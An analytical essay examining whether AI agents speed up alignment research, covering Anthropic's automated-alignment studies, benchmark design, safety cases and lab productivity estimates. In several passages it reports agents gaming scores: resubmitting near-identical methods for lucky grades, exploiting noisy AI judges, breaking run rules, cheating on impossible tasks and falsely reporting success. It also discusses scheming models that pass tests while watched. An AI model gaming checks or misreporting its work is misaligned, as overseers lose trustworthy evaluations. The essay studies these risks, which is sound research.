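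The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test data. The researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding tasks to see how much of the gain would carry over. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

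In the unsuccessful trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, results improved by only half a point. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78. It uses the strong model's preferences between replies to correct the teacher's mistakes, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect they didn't elicit the preferences well, because they had the model choose immediately, without reasoning first. A second attempt might well succeed, but it would take more of someone's time, which the five-day figure doesn't include.

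### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider range of problems. These were ten model failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into helping with a harmful request). Each team of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to improve a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero.

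Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in an open-ended conversation. The methods helped in almost every case.

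Some of this safety may have come from making the model less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with the number of questions they used, only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them.

### How the agents compared with people

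Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to pass the best human idea.

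An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the GPUs (the processors that train the models). An idea that took a researcher eight hours cost $1,200.

This comparison favours the agents in several ways. Each human researcher wrote a plan that somebody else carried out, and was scored on it without ever seeing a result, whereas the agents revised their methods after every test. A researcher who could run even a few experiments would probably have done much better. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that people could refine the promising methods that agents find.

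The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best agent methods closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

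Chen and colleagues also found that 2.4% of the agents' attempts broke the rules, and they excluded those attempts.

In a further test, the researchers gave some agents a human idea to start from and let others choose their own direction. After 30 runs of each kind, the two groups reached similar scores. All the agents could read the published literature, so even those choosing their own direction had access to human ideas. Still, a shortage of research ideas does not seem to be the bottleneck once people have chosen the problem and how to score it.

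### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model help align a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

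This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4. The agent worked directly on the large model, so nobody had to transfer a method from a smaller one. But the agent was trying to reduce the same ten failures that the score measured, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many others. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. A company could use this approach to find good training data quickly, but it would still need most of its usual process.

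### What people had to build first

The agents depended on complementary investments, which the table lists for the August study.

| Part of the harness | What it involves | Evidence of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Several benchmarks for each failure | People read about 25 test items and 25 model responses before they accept a benchmark | Methods tuned on one benchmark mostly failed on others |
| Isolated scoring | A separate program holds the hidden test data and returns only scores | No separate test |
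| Literature survey | Four agents summarise published methods before the run starts | 29.4% of the gap closed with it, 20.7% without |
| Shared forum | Agents post their results and code for one another | 23.3% closed with it, 17.1% without |
| Automated review | One monitor checks each agent's code against the rules, and another compares the code with the agent's written description | No separate test |

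*The survey and forum figures come from single runs on sycophancy. The agents in the survey comparison had no internet access.*

The figures for the survey and the forum are weak evidence. When Chen and colleagues repeated a run unchanged, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. Agents with a saved survey and no internet access even got the highest score, 29.4%, ahead of agents with the full harness. This is more likely due to luck than to any harm from internet access. Nobody yet knows which of these parts help enough to justify the resources they use.

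The evidence for using several benchmarks is much stronger. In one test, agents tuned their methods on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Every team's score rose, but the average change on benchmarks the team hadn't used was close to zero. A research group that hadn't invested in using several benchmarks would have seen rapid progress, almost none of which carried over to other benchmarks.

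Larger models required more checks. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring ten kinds of harm at once. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so they also measured how often it refused harmless ones. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected attempts. The highest-scoring of those had more than twice the winner's score. Without the check, the researchers would have reported a much larger success and ended up with a less useful model.

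The April experiment took much trial and error to set up. Wen and colleagues report "substantial effort" to make their datasets difficult to game, and they repeatedly patched the environment as agents found new shortcuts. Even then, they could use only one of their three datasets for the main experiment, because agents could score well on the other two without using the weak teacher. They also tried three ways for agents to share findings, and copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than a keyword search or a remote search tool. Little of this work produced an alignment method, but it improved later runs and so added to the team's intangible capital.

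### The hours that the headline figures leave out

Neither study reports how long the preparation took. The most useful estimate comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments. Its eight tasks took an estimated average of 30 hours each to design and build.

If the benchmarks for each of the ten alignment failures took the same 30 hours, the total would be 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. That seems plausible from the reading alone. Each failure had three to five benchmarks plus a hidden one, which means 2,000 to 3,000 items to read in total. At two minutes an item, reading them would take 67 to 100 hours, not counting benchmarks that people read and rejected. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000. Running five agents for 48 hours on all ten failures would add $9,600 in model use.

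These figures imply a short, deep dip in output. A researcher who used to develop one new training method a month would produce none for nearly two months while she built the benchmarks, and then ten within days. Her total output would catch up almost as soon as the agents started, faster than in the example of the ten researchers and their harness. The two Anthropic studies came out four months apart and share two authors, which also suggests that such preparation takes months rather than years.

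Other teams could spend less because Anthropic has publicly released its harness and benchmarks. They would save the most time on failures that the benchmarks already cover. For a new failure, somebody would have to find or build several new benchmarks and check them.

Agents might be able to do more of that work themselves. In the forum post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at Arcadia Impact describes asking agents to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it. The team's test was too easy, and the agents soon had nothing left to improve, so they built harder tests of their own. They did the same when the team repeated the run. The team considers this by far the most successful of its three projects. However, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming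 up with the ideas.

### Checking what the agents did

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking of them. Arcadia Impact's team, however, already found it difficult to evaluate the couple of hundred submissions from each of its runs, which used four to six agents for about 16 hours. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to follow as a run went on. In one project, the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well until the team questioned the agents partway through their work and found that one was resubmitting nearly identical methods to get a lucky score.

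Both accounts may be right, because the two groups checked different things. Reading one winning method and testing it on new data is fairly quick. Reconstructing a whole run, including what the agents tried and abandoned and whether they kept to the purpose of the task, means going through hundreds of submissions. A team that only needs a working method can skip that reconstruction, but will probably need it to cite the run as evidence that a model is safe. The extra checking could then cancel much of the gain.

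### Choosing experiments

TasteVal separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. A model or a person receives a problem, such as selecting the best training data for a small language model, and decides which experiments to run. The same coding agent runs every participant's experiments on a single GPU. Each participant has 40 hours of computing time. If a model needs 20 hours to match a result that took a human expert 40, its efficiency is 2.

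Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good answer is therefore improving faster than their ability to find an excellent one.

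At least one task, making a model resist prompts designed to mislead it, concerned alignment, but most resembled capabilities research. All the tasks were easy to score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring program and told the models only in general terms what counted as a good result. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts were not tested under the same conditions. Still, one would expect a loss of about half if much of the models' strength came from having a reliable score to follow.

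In this version, the models had to make their own tests, and newer models made better ones. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what the hidden test was likely to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden test scores poorly. If this improvement continues, agents could take over some of the preparation that people now do.

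The best experts were still better than the models at telling a real improvement from luck. They began by measuring how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In alignment research, this could easily mean extra checking, because somebody would have to repeat the experiments that the agent ran only once. The models and experts differed less in originality. Neither the experts' submissions nor any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature.

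TasteVal also gives a rough idea of how quickly a better harness can lose its advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn modified theirs so that Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while it waited for an experiment to finish. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, although the interval includes zero, and each run cost 53% more. At the recent pace of progress, new models deliver the same improvement in about six weeks, so a team that spent two months on such a change would have done better to wait for the next model. Opus 5.5 in the ordinary harness did about as well as Opus 5.0 in the modified one, which cost 42% more to run.

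### Fast tests and slow ones

Once the harness was ready, Chen and colleagues' agents reached, on average, about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. This suggests that they didn't need a long period of adjustment after the preparation was complete. For a team working on similar problems, any dip in productivity would therefore come almost entirely from the preparation, and would probably last weeks or a few months.

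That speed depended on half-hour training runs, which let five agents try 150 methods in two days. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each test took two days, the same five agents would need 60 days for 150 methods, unless the team bought enough computing power to run more tests at once. Capabilities researchers more often get quick feedback, so they could progress faster than alignment researchers even if agents helped both groups equally with everything else.

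The choice of problems matters at least as much. In its original title for the August study, Anthropic claimed that automated researchers could reliably mitigate alignment failures. The later paper narrowed this to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those researchers already know how to measure. Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. An unreliable score can be worse than no score. In Arcadia Impact's third project, where an AI judge graded a blog post, the agents kept resubmitting the post to exploit random variation in the grades, so it had barely changed after about 150 submissions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research lacks a reliable score.

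None of these experiments tracked a research team before and after it adopted agents. They measured what the agents produced, but not the studies that the researchers would have finished in the time they spent on benchmarks, monitors and failed test environments. Teams could also duplicate each other's work. If twenty teams used agents on the same jailbreak benchmarks, each could report a large gain within a week, even though the field needed only one of their solutions.

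## Research whose results are hard to check

Where alignment research has no reliable score, adopting agents could lead to more finished studies but no more real progress. Productivity would then look higher than it is, because nobody would be counting the work needed later to track down and repair the unsound findings that teams had accepted, perhaps after other studies had built on them. This would be the reverse of the usual J-curve, in which productivity looks too low at first because nobody counts the assets that people are building.

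Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case that this could happen. They are concerned with a research programme that reaches wrong conclusions even though no agent intends harm. They set aside cases where agents deliberately sabotage the research, and cases where the problem is so hard that people and agents know they haven't solved it.

### From proxies to a misleading safety case

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents in which each generation works with people to align the next. Together they estimate the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent. That agent then helps assess its own successor, so one bad estimate could corrupt the later ones.

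Such an estimate can take the form of a safety case. An early safety case might combine many experiments in which the model behaved well with measurements of its internal workings, and somebody would then have to decide what the combined evidence shows.

Alignment researchers can't safely observe the behaviour they care about, so they use proxies such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide what a good score on a proxy implies about a more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that people's judgement about it is systematically flawed. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. Nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, even though few could write rules for doing it, so developers can safely train a model on people's answers. But an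 agent trained on answers that people tend to get wrong will learn to make the same mistakes.

Reviewers may also find an agent's mistakes harder to catch than a colleague's, partly because agents are trained for human approval and partly because they make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may rush. Later, agents may design the metrics, and a flaw in one metric would then affect every study that used it.

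Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, people can make mistakes when combining them. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. It runs tests that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. All the tests rest on one assumption about how models work. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model passes every test. The table shows the remaining chance that the model is scheming after it passes them all.

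| Tests passed | Risk if the team treats the tests as independent | Risk after allowing for the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After ten tests, the team that ignores the shared assumption underestimates the risk by a factor of 100. Another ten tests would double its measured output but barely reduce the real risk, which cannot fall below about 2.4% until somebody tests that assumption.

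The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect shared mistakes. Agents built on the same model have the same training, human reviewers share biases, and whole groups of papers use the same methods. The team could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the team would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

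### How much evidence there is

Most of this argument is about future agents, and the evidence from existing ones is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that agents sometimes misreport work they can't do, but not that the errors escape notice, since the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

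Nobody has measured how many errors in agent-written alignment research survive review. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

A moderate rise in undetected errors could do a lot of damage. Suppose a team used to produce 10 studies a quarter, 2 of them seriously flawed, and reviewers caught three-quarters of the flawed ones. The team accepted 8 sound studies and, on average, half a flawed one. With agents, it produces 40 studies a quarter, 16 of them seriously flawed, and reviewers catch only a quarter of the flawed ones. The team accepts 24 sound studies and 12 flawed ones.

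The number of sound studies has tripled, which helps anyone who can use them one at a time. But the team's most important job is making a safety case, which might depend on ten accepted studies all being sound. If flaws occur independently, the chance that all ten are sound falls from 55% to 2%.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks only part of alignment research is this hard to evaluate. He sorts research by how people judge it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it.

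Much alignment research is normal science by this standard. Carlsmith cites two studies. One found that training models on insecure code made them misaligned in other ways, and the other found that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid its cheating without stopping it. Other researchers can repeat such experiments and test rival explanations. He considers alignment an unusually good field for experiments, because they run at computer speed and researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals much more freely than neuroscientists can a brain's.

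Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A manager might review an employee's code well enough to catch honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the manager also relies on good reasons to trust the employee.

Reviewers can mostly judge empirical alignment research from the work itself, by rerunning the experiments or testing its predictions. For conceptual research, they need more evidence about the agent that produced it. One approach is to train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, to estimate how it would do on problems they can't. A scheming model could pass this test by behaving well whenever people can check its answers. Researchers could also examine the model's internals for signs of deception.

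Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve these ways of evaluating agents. Huge numbers of automated experiments could show which review methods work, and researchers could then apply the best ones to conceptual work. If he is right, conceptual research will have a longer lag than empirical research, because its complementary investments are research projects that have to succeed first.

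### People make mistakes too

Human research also contains undetected errors. The classification of finite simple groups has a proof of about 15,000 pages, to which about 100 mathematicians contributed. In October 2026 the company Axiom finished translating it into a form that a computer can check. The theorem held up, but Axiom found errors in the published work. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that most were minor, but that 34 departures from the record were serious enough to note.

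Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make mistakes, and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until later experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers might not get the same chance, because they might discover their mistake only after a dangerous model is released. This argument is strong for safety cases but weaker for everyday research, where a team that overrates a training method for small models can find out without much harm when the method fails on the next model.

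Checking may also be easier than producing. Carlsmith points out that anyone who expects human researchers to solve alignment by themselves must believe that those researchers can recognise a solution. But researchers reviewing a colleague's work usually know that the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an agent. They also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. On the other hand, the first automated researchers don't have to be brilliant. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that people need only build an automated researcher that can help them, not find a permanent solution to the whole problem.

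Agents could do some of the reviewing, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by debating it in front of a human judge. Nobody knows how much of the reviewing they could do this way. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were divided up and they could listen to AI debaters. Bowkis and colleagues add that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that share a source of error.

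Such problems have already come up in practice. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on debate as slow going, even with a very strong team and access to automation. One unexpected obstacle was that the juries' verdicts were too correlated, and jurors who always agree give little more information than a single juror.

Commercial pressure should help, since companies also want agents to design products and do biology, where good work is hard to recognise. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but he warns that companies may automate capabilities research first and solve the harder evaluation problems too late for alignment.

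### How mathematicians check agents' work

Agents can progress quickly when their results are easy to check, as in mathematics. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. Axiom's project used the same language and took 24 days.

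Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, too many for anyone to read, but a computer can check it by compiling the code. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled it himself. Checking the original human proof was much harder. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a reviewer found a critical gap two months into the effort to verify Andrew Wiles's 1993 version, and that Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

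The agents' project also began with a brief unproductive phase. In the first attempts, agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements still need proofs and how they depend on one another. The failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the substantive code in the final proof.

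*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a newer model reproduced the proof about two months later without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. It took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours, using ordinary programming tools and a shared database, though they also had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) from the first project. The new model made Prove2Me less valuable but left the lemmas as useful as ever, because a proved lemma stays proved whichever model comes next, whereas few findings in alignment research last that well.

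This quick gain also depended on years of earlier work. The computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalising Wiles's 1995 proof in about 2005, and mathematicians spent the next two decades developing the methods and a shared library of proofs. A productivity study that began in September 2026 would have missed nearly all of that work.

Proof checkers can have faults too. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a bug it found in the proof checker Lean that let a few lines of nonsense pass as a proof of the theorem. Lean's compiled code and its logical definition gave different answers to a simple question about text, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, and a standard command showed that the "proof" relied on an extra assumption.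 Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Alignment researchers should expect to find faults in their own checking tools, and may not have such a simple way to expose them.

### What a checker for alignment would need

For the Fermat proof, Lean confirmed that each step followed from the ones before, and a separate program confirmed that the final theorem was the one mathematicians meant. Alignment researchers have partial substitutes for Lean, such as hidden benchmarks and repeated experiments, and they can use Lean itself to check theorems about oversight methods. They have very little that could replace the second program, because nobody has written an exact, agreed definition of scheming.

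Africa thinks that the main bottleneck for alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions. Africa's team has five research agendas, and the people working on three of them say they haven't yet found the right questions. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change for at least 18 months. That may be too cautious, because Africa also guessed that agents would take over well-defined mathematics 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments, and within six months agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

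Problems with known answers are probably the closest thing to a proof checker that researchers could build soon. For instance, researchers can train a hidden objective into a model and see whether an agent's auditing method finds it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other approaches: non-experts could work with agents on questions that experts can settle, or agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff.

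These tests would give a review process a track record, but they wouldn't prove that any particular finding is right. If reviewers caught all of 60 planted errors, the team could be 95% confident that the reviewers miss fewer than about 5% of similar errors. If each case takes 30 hours to prepare, as Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks did, 60 cases would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Showing that reviewers miss fewer than 0.5% would require about 600 cases, which would take one person about ten years unless agents could prepare some of them.

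Even a perfect record of catching planted errors is evidence only about similar errors. The team would also have to keep replacing the problems it took from recent research, since each new model may have been trained on the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which could make checking even more work.

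### Where to expect a lag or a false gain

The table gives a rough forecast for different kinds of alignment research, based on how people can check each one.

| Kind of work | How people can check it | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods for failures with good benchmarks | Several hidden benchmarks | Lag of weeks or months |
| Theorems about oversight methods | Lean for the proof, experts for its relevance | Short lag for proofs, longer for definitions |
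| Experiments that need interpretation | Repeated runs, new predictions, planted answers | Lag of perhaps a year or two |
| Threat models, definitions and strategy | Argument, until somebody devises a test | Long lag or lasting bottleneck |
| Safety cases built from many agent-written studies | Judgement about how the evidence fits together | False early gain |

The evidence is strongest for training methods, where automated researchers have already made rapid progress. But Chen and colleagues caution that people have to update the benchmarks as models improve, so some of the checking work will have to be repeated with each new generation.

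Experiments that need interpretation should take longer to pay off, mainly because teams need time to build a set of problems with known answers and learn which review methods to trust. A team that already has such a set could move much faster.

The lag for conceptual work is the hardest to predict. It could end suddenly if somebody finds a way to test an idea that people could previously only argue about. Carlsmith notes that this has already happened with some early ideas about deceptive models. Africa expects better ways of checking claims to speed up this work more than anything else.

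Until then, conceptual research may appear to grow fastest. Agents can write an essay on a new threat without waiting for an experiment, and Carlsmith already finds them decent at philosophy. A team could produce a hundred plausible threat models in a week without getting a better idea of which ones to worry about.

The risk of a false gain in safety cases will grow as people hand more of the judgement to AI. Teams could reduce it by focusing less on the number of studies and more on the number of separate assumptions the evidence rests on. In the earlier example, ten tests that shared one assumption left a 2.5% risk that the model was scheming. If five of them had rested on a second, independent assumption that was just as likely to be false, the ten tests would have cut the risk to 0.4%.

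## What AI companies and safety researchers report

AI companies gave their researchers coding agents before almost anyone else had them, so a delayed payoff should show up in their records first. Most of those records concern capabilities research, and each company decides what to publish. Only a few first-hand accounts cover alignment research.

### Anthropic's code and its pace of progress

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code as before 2025. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The company reported a much smaller effect on its overall progress. In April 2026 it wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace, and that AI had sped up engineering more than it had improved research judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August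 the company described the speed-up as significant but still less than double. In November, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times.

This looks like a lag between the extra code and faster progress. To test that, the table shows how fast progress should have been if the extra code had helped immediately. Kwa's basic model converts code into researcher uplift, and Redwood Research's weights convert that uplift into overall progress.

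| Quarter | Code merged per contributor | Implied researcher uplift | Predicted overall pace with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

*Level before 2025 = 1. The calculation assumes that AI helped only with code and that compute for experiments stayed on its old path.*

Even with no lag, eight times as much code would have made progress only 1.5 times as fast, so Anthropic's April statement is what one would expect if the extra code sped up progress immediately. If anything, progress sped up sooner than the increase in code would predict, since METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, when the predicted speedup was only 1.2 times.

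The code figures would probably not show a dip in productivity, since building a harness also produces code. The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic includes anyone who merged code in the previous twelve months, so a salesperson who used AI to write one script would lower the average.

### METR's estimate

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work and did not test the unreleased models itself.

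The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index scores of successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the acceleration never happened. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. Most of the team settled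 on about 2, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments explains much of the change and would put AI's contribution below a factor of 1.5.

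These figures describe the whole company, whereas a J-curve describes output relative to inputs. Anthropic has been hiring, and two of the eleven researchers METR quotes name hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum comments on the assessment. AI use is a growing cost too. According to dprkay's reading of a company graph, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, although the true cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of that. A company could therefore speed up while getting less research from each dollar it spends.

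Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to look for a dip in productivity. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted information could show other companies how to go faster.

### A slow stretch before the rise

One possible sign of a J-curve is that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. The first widely used coding agents appeared in early 2025, and a company that spent much of that year learning to use them and rebuilding its tools would have shown roughly this pattern of slow progress followed by faster progress. The slow period could also make the later acceleration look larger than it is. If it lowered the earlier average by a fifth, the real acceleration was a factor of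 about 1.5, not 1.9.

From outside, a disappointing training run would have looked the same as a reorganisation. Telling them apart would require knowing how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2025, which the company has not published. METR's view that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025 also counts against the simple explanation that the company reorganised and then became more productive as a result.

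If there was a lag, it probably lasted between about 8 and 20 months, counting from early 2025. The lower figure ends in October 2025, when progress sped up. The upper one ends in October 2026, by which time METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Both are rough, because the agents of late 2026 were far better than those of early 2025. If the early agents were never going to speed up research, the lag should be counted from a later date and would be shorter.

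Better models explain the timing at least as well as maturing workflows do. Code per contributor more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, around when Anthropic's staff began using the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. People usually learn new ways of working gradually, while a new model can reach everyone in a company on the same day. But staff who had already built good tools would also have benefited more from Mythos Preview.

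Mowshowitz notes that the public models' index scores alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the underlying rate, but that the scores of unreleased models point to a lasting increase in the rate. dprkay combined the two and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the model to use, it is 1.69 times as steep. The scores therefore can't show whether the benefits of a new model appear immediately or after ten weeks.

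Some delay is likely because a new model takes months to train. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and longest stage, show up three to six months later than improvements to the stages after it. Researchers could not remove this kind of delay by reorganising their work, or even by using each new model perfectly from the first day.

Successive estimates of the acceleration also don't show how it changed over time. In August, the private version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate of just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. Mowshowitz recalls two later figures, at least 1.5 and about 1.7, from the documents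 Anthropic publishes with its models. Adding recent internal models to the data raised the estimate from 1.7 to METR's 1.9, so the increase doesn't show that Anthropic sped up between the two estimates.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind also relies heavily on AI to write code, but *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

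About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Suppose the other 12% used to take up 12% of developers' time, and AI gave no help with the 88%. Developers would then get at most 14% more done, which would be very hard to see in a capability index. AI presumably does help with the 88%, but the calculation shows how it could write most of a company's code without making research much faster.

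The index could also stay steady even if AI is contributing. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI could be supplying the extra work needed to keep progress on its old trend.

Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a seemingly different account. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited it for the faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

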